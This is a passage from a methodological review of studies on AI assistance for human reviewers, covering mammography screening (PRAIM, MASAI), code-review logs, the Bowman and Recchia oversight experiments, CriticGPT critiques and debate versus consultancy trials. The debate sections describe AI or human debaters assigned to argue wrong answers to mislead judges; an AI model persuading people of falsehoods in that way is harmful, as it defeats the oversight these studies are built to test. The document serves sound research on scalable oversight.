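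*DoWhy*'s developers are more cautious. In a later paper of the same name, Sharma, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2021) write that such tests check some necessary conditions but that "causal assumptions cannot be fully verified". Users of the library are not always as cautious. *Rethinking Software Empirical Studies with Structural Causal Models* (2026), for example, reports placebo effects close to zero and concludes that its estimate is valid. A placebo test is still worth running because it can catch programming errors and faulty estimators.

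### Looking for difficulty that the tag missed

A better check is to compare reviews done with and without AI on something that was fixed before the reviewer chose whether to use AI, so the assistant could not have changed it. If the two groups still differ on this after adjustment, they were not comparable.

PRAIM has such a variable. The AI scored every examination, so the researchers know which ones would have triggered the safety net, whether or not anyone saw an alert. Assuming that no examination got both labels, the trigger rate among untagged examinations was 3.7% in the AI group (3,959 of 105,848) and 3.3% in the control group (3,140 of 93,915). With so many examinations, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Untagged examinations were therefore more suspicious, on average, in the AI group, so comparing examinations with the same tag does not fully remove the difference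 between the groups.

The difference is 4 extra highly suspicious examinations per 1,000. If unassisted radiologists would have found cancer in a quarter of them (a figure chosen for illustration), the AI group would have found 1 more cancer per 1,000 untagged examinations without any help from AI, about a third of the observed gap of 3.1. The published model may already remove some or all of this bias, because the difference could come from radiologists at sites with more cancer. Eisemann and colleagues' data are public, so another team could check by adding the safety-net score to the model.

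For difficulty that nobody measured, researchers can only calculate how strong it would have to be. Suppose some feature multiplies the detection rate by *R*, and is present in a share *p*₁ of assisted items and *p*₀ of the others. With an assistant that does nothing, the ratio of the two detection rates would be

[1 + (*R* − 1)*p*₁] / [1 + (*R* − 1)*p*₀].

A visible abnormality that raises the rate 20-fold would account for all of PRAIM's gain, a ratio of 1.18, if it appeared in 3.3% of the examinations read with AI and 2.0% of the others. Such an imbalance seems large but not impossible after adjustment for tag and reader. Readers' known tendency to use the usual software for suspicious cases would also tend to bias the estimate the other way, in which case 17.6% would be too low.

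The safety net provides evidence that does not depend on comparing the two groups. It showed 2,233 alerts, radiologists changed their assessment after 1,077 of them, and 204 of these women had cancer. That is 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the model's gain of 1.0. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the published definition of an accepted alert could include cases that the second radiologist had flagged independently. The count also leaves out any cancers that radiologists missed because they relied on the AI. Still, the AI very likely helped detect some of the 204 cancers.

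Vara took part in the study and had an interest in its result. The company is among the authors' affiliations, it monitored the AI's predictions during the study, and Healthcare in Europe describes the work as a collaboration with it. Its involvement matters more here than in a randomized trial with a fixed plan, because the researchers had to choose which variables and methods to use to adjust for selection, and they did so after the original plan had failed. The concern is smaller because they chose the method by simulation and published the data and code, which lets outsiders try other choices.

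### What the randomized trial adds

MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, an increase of 29% (95% interval 9% to 51%). Radiologists could not choose which women were screened with AI, so hidden differences in difficulty are a much less likely explanation for the increase. The result makes a real benefit in PRAIM more plausible.

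It does not confirm the size of that benefit. MASAI's interval includes both PRAIM's 17.6% and the 23% from standardizing on tags, and its lower end is close to the crude 8%. PRAIM's adjustment could be wrong by 10 percentage points in either direction and the two studies would still seem to agree. The agreement also looked closer when Eisemann and colleagues wrote, because they compared their result with an interim analysis of MASAI's first 80,033 participants. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the interim result as 6.1 against 5.1 per 1,000, or about 20% more.

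The studies also tested different kinds of assistance. MASAI used Transpara, a system from another company, to decide whether one or two radiologists would read each examination and to highlight suspicious areas. PRAIM always kept two readers, and its AI intervened only after a radiologist had judged a highly suspicious case to be normal. A correct estimate for one arrangement could easily be wrong for the other.

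The types of extra cancers found with AI also differed between the studies. In MASAI, 53 of the 76 additional cancers in the AI group were invasive. In PRAIM's model, invasive cancers account for only about 0.4 of the additional 1.0 per 1,000, and the increase in invasive cancers is not statistically significant. Most of the rest is ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, some of which would never have caused harm. AI can therefore find a similar number of extra cancers in two studies but benefit patients more in one than in the other.

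Finally, a detection rate leaves out the cancers that everyone missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, among MASAI's participants. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that chance could explain. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. PRAIM's published results do not yet include this follow-up, so they can't show whether the additional detections led to fewer interval cancers.

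Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, trust PRAIM much less than MASAI. They pooled PRAIM with four other non-randomized studies and found a gain of 22% (interval 8% to 37%). Three randomized or paired trials gave a pooled gain of 13% (interval −17% to +55%). They argue that confounding would produce larger and more precise gains in non-randomized studies, and they rate the certainty of the non-randomized evidence as very low.

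They are right that a narrow interval does not protect against bias. Their comparison of the two gains is less convincing, because they advise against using the pooled 13%, which combines trials of very different arrangements. They call the randomized evidence the anchor, and MASAI is the only randomized trial in it. MASAI's 29% gain is larger than both the non-randomized 22% and PRAIM's 17.6%. Their main concern is that radiologists who opted in differ from those who did not. PRAIM's adjustment for reader sets deals with much of that difference, but each radiologist's choices about which examinations to use AI on are harder to adjust for.

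A stronger test of PRAIM's method would be to randomly assign the Vara viewer at some of the same sites and compare the result with the weighted estimate from voluntary use.

### Applying the same questions to code review

A software company that gives its reviewers an optional AI assistant has records much like PRAIM's. Its log might show who reviewed each code change, how large the change was, whether the reviewer opened the assistant and whether the change later caused a bug.

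The company first needs to know what reviewers could see when they decided to open the assistant. In PRAIM, the researchers learned of the reading behaviour, which they had not anticipated, by interviewing users. In code review, reviewers probably open the assistant when they are confused, which a click log does not record. In a hypothetical example, one reviewer handles a set of changes of the same size and finds 30% of them confusing. The reviewer opens the assistant on 60% of the confusing changes and 20% of the clear ones. The reviewer misses bugs in 20% of the confusing changes and 5% of the clear ones, whether or not the assistant is used.

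| | Confusing | Clear | Changes with a missed bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted, per 1,000 changes | 180 | 140 | 13.4% |
| Unassisted, per 1,000 changes | 120 | 560 | 7.6% |

The assistant appears to raise the rate of missed bugs by almost 6 percentage points, even though the comparison holds the reviewer and the size of the change constant. A propensity score built from those variables would be the same for every change, so weighting by it would not alter the estimate.

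If the software asked reviewers how confident they were about every change before they could open the assistant, even if they never opened it, the log would contain a rough measure of the missing variable. The company could also check whether assisted changes had failed more automated tests before review began. The assistant can't have caused those failures, so a difference that remains after adjustment would suggest that the assisted changes were harder.

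The propensity score can include the size of the change and its author's experience, but it should leave out review time and the number of comments, which the assistant may affect. If the assistant helps by prompting reviewers to spend longer on a change, comparing reviews that took the same time removes part of its benefit from the estimate. Sharma and colleagues give a simulated example in which adjusting for such an intermediate step turns a true effect of 10 into a precise estimate of zero, with no sign of the error in the data.

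Some reviewers will use the assistant on every change and others on none. Each of these reviewers has records of working with the assistant or without it, but not both, so estimating its effect for them requires assuming that they would otherwise have performed like other reviewers. A report should state how many changes come from reviewers who worked both ways, since the estimate depends mainly on those changes.

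The company also has to decide what counts as a missed bug. The log includes only bugs that someone later ran into, which may be more common in heavily used parts of the product regardless of review quality. Experts could instead re-examine a random sample of assisted and unassisted changes without knowing which were which. This would give trusted labels for both groups, though the changes might still differ in difficulty.

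Randomizing even a little would help more than further adjustment. The company could use an encouragement design, in which the assistant opens automatically on a random tenth of changes. Comparing the resulting estimate with the log's estimate for similar changes would give some idea of how much hidden difficulty biases estimates from the rest of the log.

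## Interpreting how reviewers used the assistant

Random assignment determines which items get the assistant, but reviewers still decide how many questions to ask it and whether to accept its answers. Researchers who want to know which habits work often split the assisted results by what reviewers did. This brings back the difficulty confound that randomization removed, because reviewers behave differently on hard items.

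In a hypothetical study, reviewers use a chat assistant to judge 200 easy items and 200 hard ones. Longer conversations help on both kinds of item, but reviewers mostly have them on hard ones.

| | Short conversations | Long conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 144 of 160 right (90%) | 38 of 40 right (95%) |
| Hard items | 20 of 40 right (50%) | 96 of 160 right (60%) |
| All items | 164 of 200 right (82%) | 134 of 200 right (67%) |

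Long conversations seem to lower scores by 15 points overall, although they raise scores by 5 points on easy items and 10 on hard ones. A randomized comparison of assisted and unassisted items would still be fair. Item difficulty confounds only the comparison within the assisted condition, and it would also confound comparisons based on time spent, links opened or advice followed.

### People with an unreliable chat assistant

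This problem affects how we should read the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people with an unreliable assistant did better than both unassisted people and the assistant alone. Each of the two tasks had five participants, who answered 100 questions with the assistant and then 100 different ones without it. The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter language model, far weaker than current systems. On the MMLU exam questions, its only input was what participants typed. Participants could reset the conversation, which helped because the model tended to stick to its earlier mistakes.

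Participants saw the correct answer after each question, but reviewers in real oversight would not. Bowman and colleagues provided this feedback so that participants could find out which strategies worked. They seem to have learned little from it, since their assisted accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work.

The results exclude one participant from each task who did too well unassisted, scoring 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY, the timed reading test. They were excluded because the experiment was about people who know less than the model, but this also removed the highest scores from the unassisted average. If those two participants gained nothing from the assistant, including them would reduce the gain from 18 to about 15 points on MMLU and from 28 to about 23 on QuALITY.

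Participants described something like cross-examining the model. On MMLU, they asked it for facts and definitions before asking the whole question, or gave it each option as a separate true-or-false question, resetting the conversation in between. They learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic, though they sometimes accepted false claims that it made confidently. Their average confidence on MMLU rose 26 points, from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose only 18 points.

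### Shorter conversations and more correct answers

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts to see whether cross-examination explained the gains. They also had data from a replication Bowman and colleagues ran with a stronger model.

| Average number of messages sent by the participant | When the final answer was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original | 4.52 | 5.60 |
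| MMLU, replication | 3.61 | 5.80 |
| QuALITY, original | 4.53 | 4.54 |
| QuALITY, replication | 4.35 | 4.59 |

Only the MMLU differences are statistically significant. In the original MMLU data, accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages, and lower when they reset the conversation at least once.

Recchia and colleagues take this pattern as a sign of the deferral described earlier, in which participants use the model's answer only when they have none of their own. The published MMLU averages fit this interpretation well. If participants knew about 43% of the answers and guessed the rest when unassisted, deferring to the model instead of guessing would have given them 75.6%. They scored 75.4%.

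The match is weaker evidence of deferral than it looks. The calculation assumes that the model does equally well on the questions people know and the ones they don't. If it got only 50% of the unknown ones right, deferral would give 71.5%. For QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72% with the plain prompt and 77% with the best one. The second figure is close to the observed 76.8%, but Recchia and colleagues do not think deferral explains that result. Participants also sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct MMLU answer, while simple deferral takes one. They may have deferred after a long conversation, but the averages can't show whether they did.

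The rival explanation is that harder questions led to both longer conversations and more errors, as in the hypothetical study. Participants would do best when they sent no messages, because they skipped the assistant when they already knew the answer. Deferral would also produce that result, but the two explanations differ on whether questioning the assistant helped people when they did not know the answer.

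Differences between participants could also contribute to the pattern. Only four people gave the 399 original MMLU answers, so one who knew more and typed less would be enough to create some of it. The significance tests treat all 399 answers as independent, so the original *p*-value of 0.013 is probably too small. The larger difference in the replication is harder to dismiss as chance.

Recchia and colleagues argue that deferral did not help on QuALITY because participants could not read the story in five minutes and so had few answers of their own. This would explain why conversation length did not matter there. But the time limit also kept participants from sending many more messages on hard questions, so the rival explanation fits too. Participants could check the model on QuALITY by asking for a quotation and searching the story for it.

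### Telling deferral from useful questioning

Three tests would help to separate the explanations.

| Test | If reviewers simply deferred | If questioning the AI helped |
|---|---|---|
| Compare long and short conversations about the same question, among reviewers who knew equally little | Similar accuracy | Higher accuracy after long conversations |
| Look at questions where the reviewer had no idea and the AI's direct answer was wrong | Nearly all final answers wrong | Many final answers right |
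| Allow only one message on a random half of the items | Little change in accuracy | Lower accuracy with one message |

Part of the first test is possible with the existing transcripts, because all the participants in a task answered the same questions. A model with terms for each question and each participant would control for the difficulty that everyone shared, but not for personal difficulty, since a participant who happened to know an answer would still type less. The unassisted scores can't correct for this because they come from different questions. New reviewers could answer the assisted questions without AI, which would at least measure how hard each question was.

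To measure personal difficulty, researchers need to record what each reviewer thinks before the assistant responds. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) did this with the 396 questions that Riedl and Weidmann later analysed. In the main study, 650 people reported their confidence before attempting each question. A random half also answered each question alone before discussing it with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. This group corrected 54% of their wrong answers with the AI's help and abandoned 10% of their right ones.

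Whether those rates add up to a gain depends on how hard the questions are. If people get 60% right alone, the net gain is

(40% × 0.54) − (60% × 0.10) = 15.6 points.

If reviewers get more than 84% right alone, the same rates produce a loss of accuracy. Some of the corrections might also have happened without AI. The study can't rule this out because nobody answered the same question twice unassisted. A second attempt gives people time to notice a slip and lets those who guessed guess again.

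Asking people for an answer before they see the AI's advice can change how they use that advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed an earlier experiment and found that people who decided first relied on AI to a more appropriate degree, but were not necessarily better at telling when the AI was more likely than a person to be right. Researchers can measure this effect by asking only a random half of reviewers for a first answer, as Chang and colleagues did.

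Randomly assigning message limits is the cleanest test, because reviewers no longer choose the length of the conversation. It measures the value of being allowed to ask more, which designers of oversight tools also need to know.

### Two experiments with a model that was right 75% of the time

Recchia and colleagues designed their first experiment so that participants' own knowledge would be of little help. They recruited 192 people online and gave each person four two-option questions, one on contract law, one on evidence law, one on medicine and one on the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. When asked directly, GPT-3.5 got exactly three of each person's four questions right. Participants first answered alone and then talked to GPT-3.5, using tips based on the strategies that Bowman and colleagues' participants had described.

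Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting every direct answer. The half who had also read AI-written arguments for both options scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the arguments did not significantly increase how much participants improved from their first answer to their last.

If people either knew an answer or guessed, an initial accuracy of 55% means they knew about 10% of the answers. Perfectly selective deferral would then have given 10% + (90% × 75%), or 77.5%, only 2.5 points more than accepting every AI answer. Participants therefore had little to gain from their own knowledge, and on balance they lost 4 points by departing from the AI's direct answers. We would expect this result if selective deferral had produced the earlier MMLU gain, but it isn't a direct test because the model, the questions and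 the participants had all changed. Short conversations were not associated with higher accuracy this time.

In the second experiment, 106 British freelancers each worked through the same 48 two-option questions over several weeks. For each question, they estimated how likely each option was, read an answer that GPT-4 had written in advance, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. GPT-4's answers were right on 36 of the 48. A random half of the participants also received AI-written suggestions of what to look up.

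The suggestions did not improve final accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without (*p* = 0.19). Among the 67 people in the first wave, those with suggestions did slightly worse, 72% against 74%. Recchia and colleagues then revised the instructions and offered $15 per correct answer, and the difference disappeared among the next 39 people. Better incentives may have made everyone research more carefully, but the second wave was also too small to rule out a similar difference. Experts later judged that only 39% of the suggestions for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

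Another ten people did the same research without any AI and averaged 73%. Researchers did not assign them at random, and their average has a margin of error of about 9 points, so seeing GPT-4's answer could have raised or lowered scores considerably. Their scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 4 for participants who saw GPT-4's answer without suggestions. Anyone who accepted every GPT-4 answer would score exactly 75%, so the narrow spread among those who saw its answers suggests that most of them usually followed GPT-4.

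Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Several participants' comments support this explanation, including one who wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided." But difficulty could explain part of the result, because the questions GPT-4 got wrong may also be ones where web searches mislead people. The research of the ten people who worked without AI could show how often that happened, although a larger, randomly assigned group would be better.

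### Splitting results by whether the AI was right

Reviewers often do worse on items the AI gets wrong, but the AI may not cause the whole difference, because those items may also be harder for people. Suppose assisted reviewers score 85% on items the AI gets right and 45% on items it gets wrong. We can estimate how much of that gap is due to the AI by comparing these scores with those of unassisted reviewers on the same items.

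| | Unassisted accuracy | Assisted accuracy | Effect of assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 75% | 85% | +10 points |
| AI wrong | 50% | 45% | −5 points |

The gap among assisted reviewers is 40 points, but 25 of those points exist without assistance, because items that are hard for the AI are also harder for people. The AI's errors lower accuracy by only 5 points.

Splitting results by whether the AI was right is sound if researchers fix the AI's output before assigning conditions and compare assisted with unassisted reviewers on the same items. Whether the AI is right is then a property of the item, which reviewers can't influence. Jain and colleagues' finding of over-reliance comes from this kind of comparison, as does an exploratory result from Recchia and colleagues' second experiment. In that experiment, participants with research suggestions moved towards GPT-4's answer less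 than those without them when it was right, but equally when it was wrong, so the suggestions seem to have increased doubt only about correct answers.

Many studies define over-reliance without an unassisted baseline. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) counts every case in which a person follows a wrong suggestion, even if that person would have made the same mistake alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only cases in which a person changes a right initial answer to a wrong one. It notes that reliance can't be inferred when the person and the AI already agree.

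These definitions can give very different figures for the same data. Suppose reviewers initially get 50 of 100 two-option items right, and the AI is wrong on all 100. After seeing the AI's answers, they switch to the wrong option on 8 of the items they had right and to the right option on 3 of the others, leaving 45 right. Over-reliance is then 55% if we count every wrong answer that matches the AI's, 16% if we count switches among the 50 initially right answers, and 5 points if we measure the drop in accuracy. Only the last figure shows how much the AI reduced the reviewers' accuracy overall, assuming they would not have changed their answers without it.

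### When the AI changes its answer

In a conversation, the AI may not repeat the answer it gave when researchers tested it. Recchia and colleagues' first experiment included 192 conversations about questions that GPT-3.5 had initially got wrong, one for each participant. Participants reached the right answer in 72 of them (37.5%), but this may overstate how often they caught an error, because the AI may have given the right answer in some of those conversations.

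Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 had supported the right answer this time and never clearly contradicted itself, so there was no error to catch. In 40, participants had drawn out contradictions, worked out the answer from several pieces of information, or both. The other 12 were 4 apparent input mistakes, 1 use of an outside source, 1 case of prior knowledge and 6 conversations that yielded nothing useful. By this count, participants showed some skill in questioning the AI in 40 of the 192 conversations, or 21%.

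Labeling a case "AI right" because the assistant answered the question correctly in testing can also be misleading, since it may not have given the reviewer that answer. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 test runs but that people still got wrong after talking to it. GPT-4o gave the correct answer in only 36% of the more than 300 conversations, a wrong answer in 21%, and no clear answer in 43%. Classifying these conversations by the test runs would therefore overstate how often people ignored a correct answer. The figures cover only conversations after which the person answered wrongly, and GPT-4o itself did the classifying.

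Classifying conversations by the answer the AI gave each reviewer creates a different problem, because that answer depends partly on the reviewer. In 69% of those GPT-4o conversations, the person's first real prompt did not closely restate the question, and some prompts left out essential information. Reviewers who ask clear questions get more right answers from the AI, and may also be better at judging its answers. If so, comparing conversations in which the AI was right with those in which it was wrong would partly compare skilled reviewers with less skilled ones.

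Researchers who want to study conversation can still classify questions in advance by the AI's answers, as long as they keep every conversation in its original class. A comparison with unassisted reviewers then correctly estimates the effect of access to the AI on questions that it gets wrong when asked directly. The comparison does not measure how often reviewers detect an error they have seen. To measure that, researchers need to show every assisted reviewer the same prepared answer, as in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, but then they cannot observe what reviewers could learn by questioning the AI.

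## Judging published experiments on AI critiques and debate

Research on scalable oversight has concentrated on two kinds of assistance. In one, an AI writes critiques that point out possible flaws in an output. In the other, two AIs debate a question in front of a human judge. Six questions help a reader decide whether an experiment measured the effect of the assistance or something else:

1. What did the researchers assign to conditions (reviewers, items or both), and did they do it at random?
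2. Did both conditions cover the same items?
3. How did the researchers select the items?
4. Did both conditions offer equal time, information and practice?
5. Which people, items or judgements did the researchers drop?
6. Which baseline did they use?

If a paper leaves a question unanswered, the reader can't rule out a problem, but the omission isn't evidence of one, since papers often leave out details. The experiments from 2022 to 2024 used models that are now far out of date, so their designs are more useful today than their exact figures.

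### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to criticise summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a longer text, such as the setting of a story. Contractors listed as many flaws in a summary as they could find. In the assisted condition they also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt with a click and then edit.

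For each text, Saunders and colleagues used three summaries: one by the model, one by a person, and one that a person wrote to mislead, usually with a single subtle flaw. One contractor reviewed each summary with help and another reviewed it without, and neither had seen the text before. Differences in item difficulty therefore can't explain the results, but differences between contractors could, because the paper does not say how it was decided who would get help.

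Contractors found the planted flaws 45% of the time with help and 27% without. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so the 95% interval for the 18-point gain is roughly 4 to 32 points. On the model's own summaries, contractors reported at least one flaw 78% of the time with help and 54% without. That result is harder to interpret, since a contractor who accepts a bad suggestion also reports a flaw. Saunders and colleagues checked for this by asking the writers of the misleading summaries to judge the contractors' critiques. The writers considered 71% of the assisted critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones, so contractors with help did find more flaws. The researchers do not say whether the writers knew which contractors had help.

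Contractors had no time limit, and those with help spent about as long on each critique as those without. But two of the researchers' choices made an effect easier to detect. They used longer passages than the model had trained on "in order to observe a larger effect", so the gain may be smaller on short texts. They also had contractors list flaws because they expected this to be the easiest task on which to measure the benefit of assistance. They had first asked contractors to compare answers, treating the combined views of five people as correct. Human-written critiques improved accuracy on that task, but any gain from the model's critiques was within the noise, and the researchers abandoned the experiment because it needed too much labelling.

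The main results also lack an AI-alone baseline for the planted flaws. Contractors edited only 15% of the suggestions they used, so the eight suggestions alone might have covered nearly as many planted flaws as the assisted contractors did. The experiment is good evidence that the critiques helped the contractors, but it does not show how much the contractors added to the critiques.

### Critiques of code

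Two years later, another OpenAI team tested critiques of computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to point out errors in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience also reviewed the code. In the assisted condition, they started with CriticGPT's critique already in the form and could delete, edit or add comments. Contractors then rated four reviews of the same code side by side, without knowing the source of each.

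Raters preferred the assisted reviews to the unassisted ones 60.4% of the time (95% interval about 56% to 65%), and preferred CriticGPT's own reviews to the unassisted ones 62.8% of the time. The contractors' edits therefore did not noticeably raise the overall rating, but they did reduce the number of invented bugs and trivial complaints.

Raters compared reviews of the same code, so item difficulty cancels out. Contractors declined only 4% of tasks, mostly because the task was broken or not in English. These problems are unlikely to have affected one condition much more than the other. McAleese and colleagues do not say how they chose which contractors would start from an AI critique, or whether assisted and unassisted reviews took equally long. They report a median of about 50 minutes for human reviews in general.

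### Planted bugs and natural bugs

McAleese and colleagues used two sets of bugs, and neither is a random sample of the errors reviewers ordinarily face. The "human detected" bugs were errors that ChatGPT had made and a contractor had already caught. The "human inserted" bugs were subtle errors that contractors had added to ChatGPT's code. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to find.

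A study that uses only bugs somebody has already caught leaves out many of the difficult ones. Suppose half of all natural bugs are obvious and half are subtle. Unassisted reviewers catch 80% of the obvious bugs and 20% of the subtle ones, and an assistant raises these rates to 90% and 50%. Across all bugs, the assistant raises the detection rate from 50% to 70%, a gain of 20 points. But among bugs that an unassisted first reviewer caught, 80% are obvious. A second reviewer catches 68% of these without help and 82% with it, a gain of only 14 points. The comparison is fair, but it underestimates how much the assistant would help across all natural bugs.

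The inserted bugs went through a different filter. McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. Suppose the critic has a 90% chance of catching half of the bugs and a 50% chance of catching the rest, for an average of 70%. It will miss at least once in three attempts on

1 − 0.9³ = 27% of the first half and 1 − 0.5³ = 88% of the second.

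The critic's average falls to about 59% on the bugs that remain, so the filter makes the AI look worse than it is. The filter's real effect was probably smaller, because the researchers did not enforce the rule strictly and contractors checked many of the bugs against earlier critics. Training had the opposite effect, because most of CriticGPT's training data came from inserted bugs, and its advantage over ChatGPT was larger on those than on natural ones.

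Researchers still plant errors because doing so gives them a reliable answer key. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran AI reviewers on them, without human participants. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A set with more omissions would have lowered the scores, and Litvak notes that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers.

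### More flaws found, but not clearly better decisions

One result from McAleese and colleagues compares two different sets of items. They ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers that a first contractor had called flawless.

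The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% appears to cover "flawless" answers in general. Suppose CriticGPT flagged a quarter of the answers, including every answer that an unassisted second contractor would rate low. Unassisted contractors would then also give low ratings to 6% / 0.25 = 24% of the flagged answers. Reading the critiques would then have had no effect, though the flags would still have helped in choosing what to recheck. Giving the flagged answers to second contractors with and without the critiques would separate the two benefits.

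McAleese and colleagues also measured accuracy directly, using problems like those in programming contests. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick which of two solutions had passed a set of automatic tests, without running the code. Critiques made no significant difference to their accuracy. The researchers had sampled many solutions from ChatGPT to find pairs that people would struggle to tell apart, and the critic, an early version, couldn't spot the bugs in them either. This result may therefore apply only to items that are hard for both people and the AI.

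Both OpenAI teams found that critiques helped reviewers report more flaws, but neither showed that a model's critiques helped people choose the better of two answers. Finding flaws is part of good oversight, but a reviewer who finds flaws in both answers still has to decide which answer's flaws are worse.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for checking whether lawsuits meet the requirements for a default judgment, a court ruling against a defendant who has not responded. In 204 paired comparisons, reviewers were about 88% accurate without the assistant and 5.3 percentage points more accurate with it, and they took 24% to 34% less time. If the same person judged each case both times, the order of the two reviews matters, as in any crossover study.

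### Arguments that did not help

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their judges. Debate should favour true answers if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Two early experiments used human writers in place of AI debaters.

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about the long stories in QuALITY. They gave 194 online workers 90 seconds per question to choose between two answers. Workers could search the story in all three conditions. In the first they had only the story, in the second they also saw quotations that the writers had picked, and in the third they saw the quotations and the arguments. Workers alternated between the conditions in a random, counterbalanced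 order and never judged the same question twice.

The researchers chose wrong answers that had fooled hurried readers in earlier work, that careful readers had named the most tempting, or both. They report accuracy separately for each type.

| Why they chose the wrong answer | Story only | With quotations | With quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reasons | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
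| Fooled hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Tempted careful readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

The conclusion depends on the baseline. Providing quotations and arguments together raised accuracy by 1 to 5 points over the story alone, but adding arguments to the quotations lowered it by 2 to 5 points. The second comparison is the right one for judging the arguments, because both conditions include the quotations.

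The time limit probably did not cause the disappointing result. Workers with arguments took a median of only 57 seconds, and limits from 60 to 120 seconds made little difference in a pilot. Accuracy rose by about 4 points with practice in every condition, but the alternating order should balance this effect. About 6% of workers lost access to the task after failing attention checks. The released data cover 1,472 questions, so this is one of the few oversight experiments with many items.

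*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by the same team, tested whether judges do better when they see the two sides answer each other. The team added counter-arguments and gave judges five minutes per judgement. They tried out 32 judges and kept the best 16. Judges were right 72.2% of the time after the counter-arguments and 74.8% of the time without any arguments, which was not a significant difference. The degrees of freedom in one of the main statistical tests correspond to 13 judges, so three of the 16 may have dropped out or lacked data for some condition. Parrish and colleagues do not describe how they divided the questions between conditions.

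Judges could also abstain, which removes questions after assignment. Among the questions they answered, they were right 77.7% of the time with arguments and 81.0% without. When the researchers paid more for abstaining, judges skipped more questions, and their accuracy rose to 82.9% with arguments and 83.0% without. The arguments may have done less harm because judges were more cautious, but the remaining questions were probably also easier. The higher payments came in a later round, so practice may have contributed too.

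Together, the two experiments suggest that short written arguments help judges little when they can search the text themselves. The fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study, who read AI-written arguments for opposite verdicts, did not improve significantly either.

### Debate compared with a single adviser

Later experiments hid the story from the judges, who had to rely on the debaters and on short verified quotations. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, including members of New York University's debate team, as debaters and judges. They compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions one expert who argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

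Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (*p* = 0.04). If every session were independent, the 95% interval for the 10-point difference would run from about 0 to 21 points. The true margin of error is probably wider because the same people and stories appear in multiple sessions.

Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they did not perfectly control data collection. Debates began in February 2023, but they developed consultancy only in June, and the group of debaters changed over the period. By June the judges had more practice, which should favour consultancy, but the people trying to deceive them may have improved as well. The researchers randomly assigned debaters to answers, but they do not describe randomly assigning questions or judges to debate or consultancy. They report further checks that partially control for these differences.

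Differences between judges could matter greatly. The two best judges were right in all 36 debates they judged, so the others were right in about 80% of theirs. If those two had judged no consultancies, excluding them would cut the gap from 10 points to about 6. Picking the top scorers afterwards exaggerates their skill, so this would not prove that they caused the difference, but it shows why readers need to know how many consultancies each person judged.

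Unequal information is a less likely explanation, because judges did worse in consultancies even though consultancies revealed more of the story than debates did (5.8% compared with 3.5%). Both formats had the same total word limits per round, and consultancies lasted longer.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger and more controlled experiment with AI debaters, mainly GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers recruited 30 judges and kept 21, based on agreement with other judges and the quality of their explanations rather than on accuracy, which would have favoured judges who happened to do well. After five weeks of practice, each judge received 47 test questions, with no feedback during the test. The researchers randomized the answers' position and assignment, and limited every transcript to 900 words so that debate would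 not gain an advantage from providing more text.

Judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. Debate's advantage over consultancy was significant both when judges only read a transcript (*p* = 0.001) and when they could ask questions (*p* = 0.048).

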